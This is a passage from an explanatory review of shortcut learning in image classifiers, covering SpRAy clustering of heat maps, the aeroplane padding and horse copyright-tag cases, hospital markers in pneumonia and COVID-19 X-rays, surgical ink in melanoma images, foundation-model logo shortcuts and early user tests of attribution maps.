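2. Shrink all the maps to the same small grid. The researchers used 20 by 20 squares and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
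3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. Calculate how many separate groups the links form, and assign each map to a group.
5. Show the groups to a person, who decides what the maps in each group have in common.

The researchers also used a method called t-SNE to plot the maps as points on a flat diagram, with similar maps close together. This step is optional, but it helps people see the groups.

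The fourth step uses a result from graph theory. Let *W* be a table with a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let *D* be a table with each map's number of links on its diagonal. The table *L* = *D* − *W* is called the graph Laplacian. It has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, and the number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them.

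Take four maps, with A linked to B and C linked to D. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins B to C, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. There is now only one zero, but the jump from 0.10 to 2 still points to two groups. SpRAy looks for this jump, called the eigengap. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of *L* so that they could compare categories of different sizes.)

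SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector model's horse maps into four groups. One group marked the horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two marked the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. When the researchers ranked the 20 categories by how clearly their maps split into groups, horses came first for the Fisher vector model and sixth for the network. Someone who didn't know about the tag and started at the top of the Fisher vector ranking would have checked the horses first. The researchers already knew about the tag, so this was a check of the method.

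### The aeroplanes and the padding

Using SpRAy, the researchers did find a new problem in the deep network, which had seemed sound in the horse comparison. The network accepts only square pictures. To make a photograph square, the researchers shrank it and filled the empty space by repeating the pixels along its edge, a step called padding. For a wide photograph of an aeroplane in a clear sky, padding adds smooth blue bands at the top and bottom. The network had learned to treat such bands as evidence for "aeroplane".

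The researchers had already inspected the network's heat maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this. SpRAy's eigenvalues for the aeroplane maps had unusually large gaps, and the diagram showed a small, separate group in which the relevance was concentrated along the top and bottom borders.

This is the best evidence in either paper for automated search, because experts read the right maps and still missed the padding. It also shows the weakness of single-number summaries. By the ratio of outside to inside relevance, aeroplanes were among the categories in which the network used the background least, because averaging over the whole category hid the pictures in which the padding mattered.

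Nobody could have found this shortcut by looking through the original photographs either, because the padding, unlike the tag, appeared only when the researchers prepared the pictures for the network.

They tested their suspicion by making the pictures square in other ways and measuring the average change in the network's aeroplane score. For photographs of aeroplanes, every alternative lowered the score:

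| Way of making the picture square | Effect on the aeroplane score |
|---|---|
| Fill with sky blue | Smallest fall of the uniform fills, and smaller than for cropping |
| Crop to a square | Larger fall than with sky blue |
| Fill with a random plain colour | Considerably larger fall than with sky blue |
| Fill with random noise | Largest fall |

They also tried filling the space with a mirror image of the picture's edge, which lowered the score too.

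The noise result alone would not prove much, because noisy borders could disrupt the network's predictions in general. Comparing sky blue with other plain colours is a fairer test, because the fills are equally smooth. In photographs without aeroplanes, smooth bands of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, which general disruption would not easily explain. The effect was stronger for about 3,800 wide photographs, with bands at the top and bottom, than for about 900 upright ones, with bands at the sides. This fits the heat maps, which were brightest at the top and bottom.

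The padding was a smaller fault than the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues say the network did not mainly depend on the padding to recognise aeroplanes. They report average changes in the score, but not how many classifications changed. They still warn that the network might often detect aeroplanes that aren't there when a camera is pointed at an empty sky.

The Fisher vector model also reacted strongly to plain backgrounds in aeroplane photographs, especially at the top left. SpRAy's eigenvalues gave little sign of this, so the researchers had to look closely at the diagram to notice it. The case shows that sorting heat maps can find an unsuspected shortcut but not how often it does, because the researchers don't say how many of the groups they examined were uninteresting.

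### Recent tests of automated search

In an April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on shortcuts they already knew. They wanted to use it to label the pictures that contained the shortcut, because many methods for repairing a Clever Hans classifier need such labels. They used five tasks, four of them in two versions with different mixtures of pictures. Those versions had only 1,000 training and validation pictures in total, with 10 in the rarest combination of class and shortcut.

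The last column of the table gives the lowest label accuracy of any group. A figure of 20% means that only a fifth of the pictures SpRAy put in that group belonged there.

| Task | Shortcut | Versions with usable labels | Lowest accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 2 of 2 | 81.8% and 98.4% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 1 of 2 | 20.0% |
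| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 1 of 2 | 64.5% |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 1 of 1 | 63.4% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 0 of 2 | none |

Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy is reliable only when the shortcut is simple and clearly separable. SpRAy put 30 pictures in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 6 belonged there. This surprised them because SpRAy had been showcased on a watermark.

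However, their watermark was harder to find than the horse tag. It was on every picture and varied only in opacity, and only 2% of the pictures had an unusual version. The horse tag was either present or absent, and it was on a fifth of the pictures in its class. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that SpRAy needs a distinct pattern that recurs often enough to form a group.

The labels in the table also took a lot of human work. Delzer and Bender tried four standard programs for dividing the maps into groups, but only DBSCAN produced usable labels, and only occasionally. They had to try many settings and then draw the groups by hand on diagrams like those of Lapuschkin and colleagues. The most important setting was which layer of the network to take the relevance scores from, and the best choice differed between tasks. They could recognise a good diagram because they already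 knew the shortcut. They doubt that someone without that knowledge, the kind of person an automated search is supposed to help, could get the same results.

Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have been useful leads. In the tissue pictures, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some images and happened to appear in only one class. In the blond task, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these as distractions because they were looking for something else, but a person searching for unknown shortcuts would want to know about both. An edit test could show whether the models relied on them.

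Poor labels can also make a repair less effective. On the watermark task, the uncorrected model had an average accuracy of 51.3% across the four combinations of class and watermark. One repair method, RR-ClArC, raised this to 68.7% with correct labels but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's labels. The difference may be partly due to chance, since the researchers had only two validation pictures of each rare combination to help them choose between repaired models.

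Delzer and Bender also found that heat maps that looked clear to them were not always easy for a program to sort, while less readable maps of the squares often were. Sorting depends on the maps being consistent within a group and different between groups.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, criticise SpRAy for a different reason. SpRAy compares maps square by square, so it tends to group them by where the bright region is rather than what it contains. Hinns and Martens expect that a watermark that moved between corners would produce several groups instead of one. The horse result is some evidence for this, since SpRAy made separate groups for the same tag in upright and wide photographs.

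Their alternative averages the heat over named parts of a picture, such as "mane" or "hooves", which a segmentation program outlines first. For each part, they average the attribution scores of its pixels and take the absolute value. They then average these values over many pictures and list them in a table. Because the values are grouped by part, it doesn't matter which corner a watermark is in.

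Hinns and Martens tried this on a model that told horses from zebras, after placing watermarks in random corners of zebra pictures. The average attribution was 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. A reader can see from these averages, without opening a heat map, that the watermark mattered more per pixel than the mane.

The method can list only what the segmentation program outlines and names. In an experiment on ordinary photographs, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve distinctive parts of each kind of object, such as a Chihuahua or a fire engine, and edited the lists by hand. Such a list could easily omit a copyright tag that nobody expected. The program can also choose the parts itself, but it would probably not name a band of padding, which looks like more sky. So the table solves the problem of the moving watermark but could miss the aeroplane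 shortcut, which SpRAy found because the padding was always in the same place.

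## Medical image classifiers that read hospital markers and skin ink

Classifiers for pneumonia, COVID-19 and melanoma have all relied on shortcuts. Researchers published heat maps in all three cases, and the maps highlighted plausible shortcuts. But each time researchers already had other reasons to suspect a shortcut, and the best confirmation came from changing the images or the training data. The maps helped most with COVID-19, where they suggested features to test, and least with melanoma, where photographs with and without ink had already shown that the classifier relied on ink.

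### Pneumonia and the metal markers

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether pneumonia classifiers work at hospitals that supplied none of their training images, a check called external validation. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of care providers in Indiana.

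They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
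| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The 0.931 looks suspicious even without the Indiana column, because the same model did much worse within either hospital. The two hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia: 34.2% of the X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. In the pooled collection, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of those without it. For a rule that gives just two scores, a high one for Mount Sinai and a low one for NIH,

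AUC = ½ (1 + share of pneumonia X-rays scored high − share of other X-rays scored high)

which comes to ½ (1 + 0.91 − 0.20), or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on their test pictures and got 0.861, without using anything in the X-rays themselves.

The Indiana result points to the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. The AUC fell from 0.931 on the pooled data to 0.815 in Indiana, which was still higher than when the model was tested on either training hospital alone. The drop therefore reflects a pooled figure that overstated the model's skill, rather than worse performance on Indiana's X-rays. Only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. With so few cases, external validation could easily miss a moderate fault. The two models trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospitals,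 although each did significantly worse at the other's hospital.

A pneumonia classifier can exploit these differences only if it can recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do only that. It identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH test pictures, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

Their heat maps explain this separate network, not the pneumonia classifiers. They divided each X-ray into a 7 by 7 grid and calculated how strongly each square indicated that the image came from NIH. The strongest squares covered a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. These tokens often looked different at different hospitals.

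Covering the bright token would probably have left the network with plenty of other clues, such as differences in image processing or compression. In a sample of 100 NIH pictures, an average of 35.7 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. A square in the last layer of such a network also draws on pixels outside its borders, so this count may exaggerate how widely the clues were spread.

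The researchers confirmed this with an experiment on the training data. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on pooled test pictures | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
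| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, the better the classifiers did on X-rays pooled from those hospitals and the worse they tended to do on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were equal, the two scores were almost the same. This is strong evidence, obtained without a heat map, that the classifiers used the hospital to predict the diagnosis. It doesn't show which features they used to recognise the hospital. Swapping the metal tokens between X-rays would have tested one candidate, but Zech and colleagues do not report doing this.

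The researchers also found that a network trained to tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays made no mistakes on 6,254 test pictures. They worked out why only when they looked through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency pictures with inverted colours, so that air looked white. Like the sepia tint that LIME could not explain, an inversion affects the whole picture, so a heat map would be a poor way to reveal it. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, at 41.1% against 32.8%, so even a classifier built for one hospital could use the difference between the departments' images as a shortcut.

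External validation can also miss a shortcut that works at several hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. Many of the X-rays with this diagnosis in the NIH collection already show the tube. A classifier that relied on the tubes might pass a test at any hospital that treats patients the same way, but it would fail in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

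### COVID-19 and the X-rays from two sources

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported accurate COVID-19 classifiers. Their positive X-rays came from one source and their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label. This made DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspicious (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

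DeGrave and colleagues trained classifiers on a similar mixture. It combined 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH with 408 X-rays, 312 of them positive, from a public repository of images from journal articles and websites. They tested these classifiers on a second dataset, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, and also trained classifiers on it. They expected this dataset to contain fewer shortcuts because all its images came from one region.

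The classifiers trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new pictures from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish ones. Those trained on the Spanish dataset scored 0.995 at home and 0.70 on the first dataset. In the first comparison, about half of the advantage over guessing disappeared. (A news item from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) describes this as accuracy falling by half, which would be a much bigger drop.)

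A classifier can do worse on outside data for reasons other than shortcut learning, and DeGrave and colleagues tested some of them. Journals may favor X-rays in which COVID-19 is easy to see, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and the positive cases included patients with normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of the disease. Classifiers trained on the Spanish data then scored 0.973 on X-rays from the same source and 0.74 on outside X-rays, so most of the gap remained. Simpler models did not close the gap either.

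By this stage, the outside data had shown that something was wrong but not what. The researchers then made heat maps with an attribution method called expected gradients. It compares the X-ray with many reference pictures, in this case negative training X-rays, and gives pixel *i* the score

φᵢ = average of (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the pixel's brightness in the X-ray and *x*′ᵢ is its brightness in a reference picture. The derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ measures how fast the model's output *f* changes with that brightness, at a random point between the reference and the X-ray. If the output is three times one pixel's brightness, and that brightness is 0.8 in the X-ray and 0.2 in the reference, the pixel's score is (0.8 − 0.2) × 3 = 1.8, which equals the difference in output between the two pictures.

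The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted left and right markers, printed arrows, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the shoulders. To check that the maps were faithful to the model, DeGrave and colleagues took 100 X-rays that the model had classified as negative and replaced the top-scoring 10% of pixels with those of an average positive X-ray. This changed the output more than replacing the same number of random pixels did.

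They also looked for differences by training two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. They trained two more networks to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushed the generators to copy whatever separated positive X-rays from negative ones. Converting an image and then converting it back also had to reproduce the original, which discouraged needless changes. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they often added or removed markers and changed the image borders too.

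This method can show a change in texture or brightness that would be hard to interpret on a heat map. On its own, it only shows how the groups of pictures differ, which may not be what a classifier uses. The researchers fed the generated pictures to their classifiers, which reliably gave the opposite answer. This links the combined changes to the classifiers' answers, but because the generators changed the lungs and the markers together, the test can't separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the shortcuts.

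The manual edits could separate them. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders into the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive X-rays. The paper gives the model's output as log odds, *s*, which the last column below converts to a probability using 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

| Edit | Log odds before and after | Probability of COVID-19 before and after |
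|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray receives the positive one's marker | −13.86 and −0.01 | 1 in a million and 50% |
| Positive X-ray receives the negative one's marker | 10.00 and 4.37 | 99.995% and 98.8% |
| Negative X-ray with shoulders moved up | −11.24 and −4.77 | 1 in 76,000 and 0.8% |

As a control, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The published p-values imply that none of the random swaps lowered the positive picture's score by more than the marker swap did, and that only four raised the negative picture's score by more. The marker's effect therefore can't be explained by the editing alone.

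The marker had a large effect on the negative X-ray, but neither swap would have changed the answer at a cut-off of 50%. An edit test that counts only changed answers, as the spurious score does, would have found no effect. The figures are for individual pictures, so they don't show how often a marker decides the diagnosis.

In this case, the heat maps gave the researchers useful leads. They might have thought of the markers anyway, since Zech and colleagues had described them two years earlier. The markers also stood out when DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the X-rays from each source. The position of the shoulders was less obvious, and the maps prompted that edit. But the researchers already expected a shortcut and had thousands of pictures to compare. Janizek told the Allen School that a system might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems only become clear across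 many. A randomised study of clinicians later examined whether doctors would notice such problems from a map.

Some shortcuts in COVID-19 data have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can distinguish a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut. The networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method needs no heat map and can be used before anyone trains a diagnostic model, but it finds only shortcuts based on properties someone has thought to test, and it doesn't show whether a given classifier uses them. *A Pipeline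 for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also recommends checking the data first, and names shortcut learning as a major reason why so few COVID-19 imaging models were fit for clinical use.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good results on outside data can still come from shortcuts. They found that even in X-rays from new hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the beam had entered from the front or the back. They conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

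The warning is sound, but the evidence for "a minority" is weak. A shortcut helps at a new hospital only if its correlation with the disease also holds there. For the beam's direction, the correlation reversed. According to the paper's summary of its datasets, the beam entered from the front in 26% of the pictures in the mostly positive repository and 40% of the negative NIH pictures. In Spain, it did so in 58% of positive and 5% of negative X-rays, which would have hurt a classifier trained on the first dataset. Men were overrepresented among the positive X-rays in Spain, as they were in the repository, but only by about 8 percentage points. By the formula for two-score rules, a model that used only the patient's sex would have an AUC of about 0.54 there, far below 0.76. The correlation with patient positioning did hold and could explain more. It is still unclear how much of the remaining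 performance came from the lungs.

### Ink beside the mole

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with a violet pen before removing it, so a classifier can learn to treat the ink as a sign of melanoma. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested for this in a network trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device in Europe. The network was therefore closer to clinical use than the models in the two X-ray studies.

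The researchers designed the study to test the effect of the ink. They photographed 130 lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it. They also cropped the ink out of the pictures. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Pictures | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles called melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
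| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false positives. Because this edit test was done on the patient's skin, artifacts from image-editing software can't explain the result. The ink moved at least 42 of the 91 lesions that the network originally called harmless into the melanoma class. This gives a spurious score of at least 0.46, which is between Adebayo and colleagues' thresholds for normal and spurious models. The network relied on the ink heavily enough to be dangerous, but it clearly used the lesion as well.

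The ink barely affected the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks the lesions, because it tended to raise the scores of harmless moles and melanomas alike. But the cut-off for calling a lesion a melanoma stayed the same, so many harmless moles crossed it. A hospital that checked only the AUC could have missed a fault that would send many healthy patients for unnecessary treatment.

Cropping gives weaker evidence about the ink, because it also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the picture. The network produced 3 false positives on the cropped pictures and 17 on the uncropped pictures without ink, so something other than ink must also have been misleading it.

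Winkler and colleagues made heat maps with a basic gradient method and report that the maps linked the ink to the extra false positives. This helps rule out the possibility that some other difference between the paired photographs, such as the lighting, caused the errors. But the paired photographs would have been convincing without the maps, which could not have measured how many diagnoses changed. The maps also don't show how the network came to rely on ink. The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common beside the melanomas in its training pictures.

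Testing the classifier on another clinic's images would have been less reliable than using the paired photographs, because doctors there might also mark mainly the lesions they suspect. The ink would then still predict melanoma, and the classifier would score well.

### Shortcuts inherited from a foundation model

The classifiers described so far learned their shortcuts from labelled pictures. Many newer ones start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection of pictures, usually without labels for any particular task. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers called a representation, which other people use to build classifiers. A shortcut in the representation can therefore spread to many classifiers.

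Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts by asking why a foundation model treats two pictures as similar. The usual measure of similarity multiplies the two representations number by number and adds up the results. Their method, BiLRP, uses LRP to trace each number back to the pixels and then combines the results for the two pictures:

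BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(*x*)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(*x*′))

Φₖ(*x*) is the *k*th number in the representation of picture *x*, and ⊗ means multiplying every share in one picture by every share in the other. Suppose two X-rays have the representations (3, 1) and (2, 4), so their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. If printed text accounts for 90% of the first number in both X-rays and none of the second number, the text in one X-ray paired with the text in the other contributes 2.7 × 1.8 = 4.86, nearly half of the similarity.

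They applied this to PubMedCLIP, a foundation model trained to match medical images with captions, and found that positive COVID-19 X-rays resembled each other largely because of printed annotations. A simple classifier built on PubMedCLIP averaged 88.6% accuracy across the two classes. It misclassified as positive none of the negative NIH test images, but 40% of the negative images from the kind of repository DeGrave and colleagues had used.

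Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these errors to the annotations. NIH pictures tend to have annotations in the upper right corner, and the classifier had learned to treat an annotation there as evidence against COVID-19. The heat maps fit this explanation, but the confirmation is weak, since the 40% is only 10 of 25 pictures. The negative pictures in the repository were also harder to classify for medical reasons. In the version that DeGrave and colleagues used, 81 of the 96 negative pictures showed another kind of pneumonia, compared with about 1% at NIH, so a classifier that looked only at the lungs might make more mistakes on them too. Erasing or swapping the annotations would have distinguished the two explanations.

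The researchers did run an edit test on ordinary photographs. CLIP, the general model on which PubMedCLIP is based, treated two garbage trucks as similar because of a printed logo in the lower left corner. The researchers built classifiers for eight kinds of truck on several foundation models, then pasted a similar logo into all 400 test pictures. Accuracy with CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and 55.1% of its mistakes were now trucks wrongly labelled "garbage truck". With two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. When the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, the logo barely reduced accuracy. This is convincing evidence about CLIP, although earlier work had already reported that classifiers use logos to recognise garbage trucks.

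The evidence from fish is more mixed. The maps for all three foundation models highlighted the people holding the fish. On pictures with people, rebalanced so that a person's presence no longer helped predict the species, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins and from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR. On pictures without people, reported in the supplement, Barlow Twins scored 81.1%, which fits the explanation that people caused the drop, but SimCLR scored 78.4%, no better than with people. The accuracy figures alone therefore don't clearly show that people were SimCLR's problem. Its mistakes are stronger evidence, since over 70% of them involved the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for a model trained with labels.

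Kauffmann and colleagues also studied factory inspection, where a model learns what defect-free products look like and flags anything unusual. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported Clever Hans effects for this task in every model it examined, although Kauffmann and colleagues describe their later paper as the first to show them in learning without labels. The later paper adds a test of what happens when conditions change. One simple model flagged a product if its picture differed too much from the most similar training pictures. Heat maps showed that the model responded mostly to the real defects but also to parts of the background. They did not make clear why it responded to the background.

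To find out, the researchers divided each map by level of detail, from broad shapes to fine grain. Much of the irrelevant evidence was in the fine grain, such as the individual hairs of a toothbrush. This suggested shrinking the pictures with a better method, which smooths out fine grain, an edit that the bright background alone would not have suggested. The pictures improved, but the share of defective products that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Part of this rise may be due to the cut-off, as with the skin ink, because smoothing lowered the scores of all the products. When the researchers blurred the pictures before they reached the model, so that it could not use the fine grain, its overall performance was nearly the same with either shrinking method.

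## Early user tests with a known answer: captions and swapped backgrounds

In the horse, X-ray and skin cases, the researchers read the heat maps themselves. Three other teams showed maps to outsiders and could check their answers. In one experiment, people could not tell from the maps whether a network relied on a photograph or on the caption written across it. In another, people gave lower ratings to a dog-breed classifier that relied on backgrounds, but only with two of the three kinds of map. In the third, the only one with a control group that saw no maps, the maps made people slightly better at predicting what a network would recognise.

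### Gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

The caption and background tests used gradient-based maps. The gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ, where *S* is the network's score for picture *x*, is the same derivative used in expected gradients, the method from the COVID-19 study. Integrated gradients works like expected gradients but uses one reference picture *x*′, usually plain black, instead of many.

| Map | Score for pixel *i* |
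|---|---|
| Gradient | Size of ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ at the picture itself |
| SmoothGrad | Average of ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ over many copies of the picture with random noise added |
| Integrated gradients | (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × average of ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ along the straight path from *x*′ to *x* |

Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) showed that the gradient at a pixel can change sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person. Averaging the gradients over about 50 noisy copies of a picture smooths out these changes.

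*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which can credit a pixel even where its gradient is zero. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 0.4, then stays at 1. If the pixel's brightness in the picture is 0.8, its gradient is zero, so a gradient map leaves it dark even though it produced the whole score. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the picture. With a black reference, the gradient is 2.5 for the first half of the path and zero for the second, which averages 1.25. Multiplying that by the brightness of 0.8 gives the pixel its full score of 1. However, a pixel with the same colour as the reference always scores zero, so with a black reference, a black dog won't show up on the map, however much the network relies on it.

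Smilkov and colleagues had no known right answer to compare their maps with, so they judged them by eye. Among other things, they checked whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. A correct map of the wolf classifier would fail that test. Anyone who picks a method because its maps look sensible may therefore pick one that hides shortcuts.

### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

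Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a one-word caption at the bottom of each. The noise level was the chance that the caption was a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the name of the class. They trained four networks, each with a different noise level, such as 0% or 30%, so each could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

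To see what the networks had learned, the researchers tested them on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network relied on the picture. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level, even when the captions were always right. For cucumbers, which of the two mattered more varied by network, and accuracy without captions rose with the noise level.

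Kim and colleagues call this an approximate ground truth. It is only approximate because high accuracy without a caption shows that the picture is enough for the network, but the network may still use a caption when there is one. Writing "cucumber" on a photograph of a cab would have tested directly whether it does.

Fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk took part in the user test, which used the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type (SmoothGrad or integrated gradients). In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network on a 10-point scale. Workers also rated their confidence on a 5-point scale.

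Workers using the maps chose the right answer only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fifty workers completed six tasks each, giving 300 answers. If these were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way, but it is probably somewhat larger because each worker answered six times. The maps may therefore have helped slightly, but they didn't make the answer obvious.

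The mistakes about cabs are more informative than the average. When the network was trained on reliable captions, workers wrongly rated the caption as more important than the picture, although the network relied mainly on the picture. When it was trained on random captions, they saw no clear difference in importance between the two. The right answer is much more certain in the second case, because a random word carries no information about the class, so the network had no reason to use it.

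Printed letters may stand out on a map simply because they have sharp edges. Smilkov and colleagues warn that multiplying gradients by the picture's pixel values, as integrated gradients does with a black reference, can carry edges from the picture into the map. This can't be the whole explanation, since SmoothGrad doesn't multiply by pixel values. Whenever one kind of map gave the right answer, the other did not, so a user with both would have had to guess which was right.

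Workers were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence was no guide to whether an answer was correct. This is a problem for anyone using maps as a check. In the slides for *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, Kim states the result a little more broadly than the paper does, describing people as "very confident even when they are wrong".

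This task was easier than ordinary debugging in that the questions named the caption as one of two possibilities, so the workers did not have to notice it themselves. But crowd workers may be worse at reading maps than engineers. The study also had no control group, so it could not show whether the maps made people's answers worse. Without maps, many people would probably have assumed, correctly, that the cab classifier relies on the cab.

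The paper's main purpose was to introduce a rival to heat maps, so readers might distrust its bad result for the maps. But Kim and two coauthors had also helped invent SmoothGrad, so they were reporting a failure of their own method.

### Concept activation vectors

Their alternative, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), measures how a network responds to a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes. The user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and runs both sets through the network as far as a chosen layer. That layer turns each picture into a list of numbers. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two sets, and the direction that leads most directly from "random" to "striped" is the concept activation vector, *v*. For a picture of a zebra,

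sensitivity = (gradient of the zebra score at that layer) · *v*

If the gradient is (2, −1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

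On the caption networks, the TCAV scores closely followed the accuracy on photographs without captions. But Kim and colleagues did not give the workers these scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better with TCAV than with maps. TCAV also requires the user to name the concept first, so, like an edit test, it can only confirm a shortcut the user already suspects.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

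The caption test had combined two questions, whether the maps show a shortcut and whether people act on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) separated them in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. Some of the same researchers introduced the spurious score in a study two years later.

For the first question, they cut birds and dogs out of their photographs and pasted every bird onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures got 97% right on new ones of the same kind. It also got 97% right on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so the animals added nothing to its accuracy.

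The researchers then made maps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with two targets, using a similarity index on which identical images score 1. The strict target spread all the relevance evenly over the background and put none on the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored about 0.07. The looser target was the map for the same background without an animal, with the animal's outline blanked out. Against this target, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. Random noise scored almost zero.

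Noise is an easy baseline to beat, however. The same paper compares maps of pictures of clothing from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad, had the top score of 0.98 on the backgrounds and still scored 0.92 on the clothing. Plain gradient maps scored 0.83 on the backgrounds and 0.70 on the clothing. Two maps can evidently look alike just because they come from the same picture and the same method. The published examples do show relevance on the sky and the bamboo, but maps from a sound network on the same pictures would have been a better comparison than noise.

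### Dog-breed models for sale

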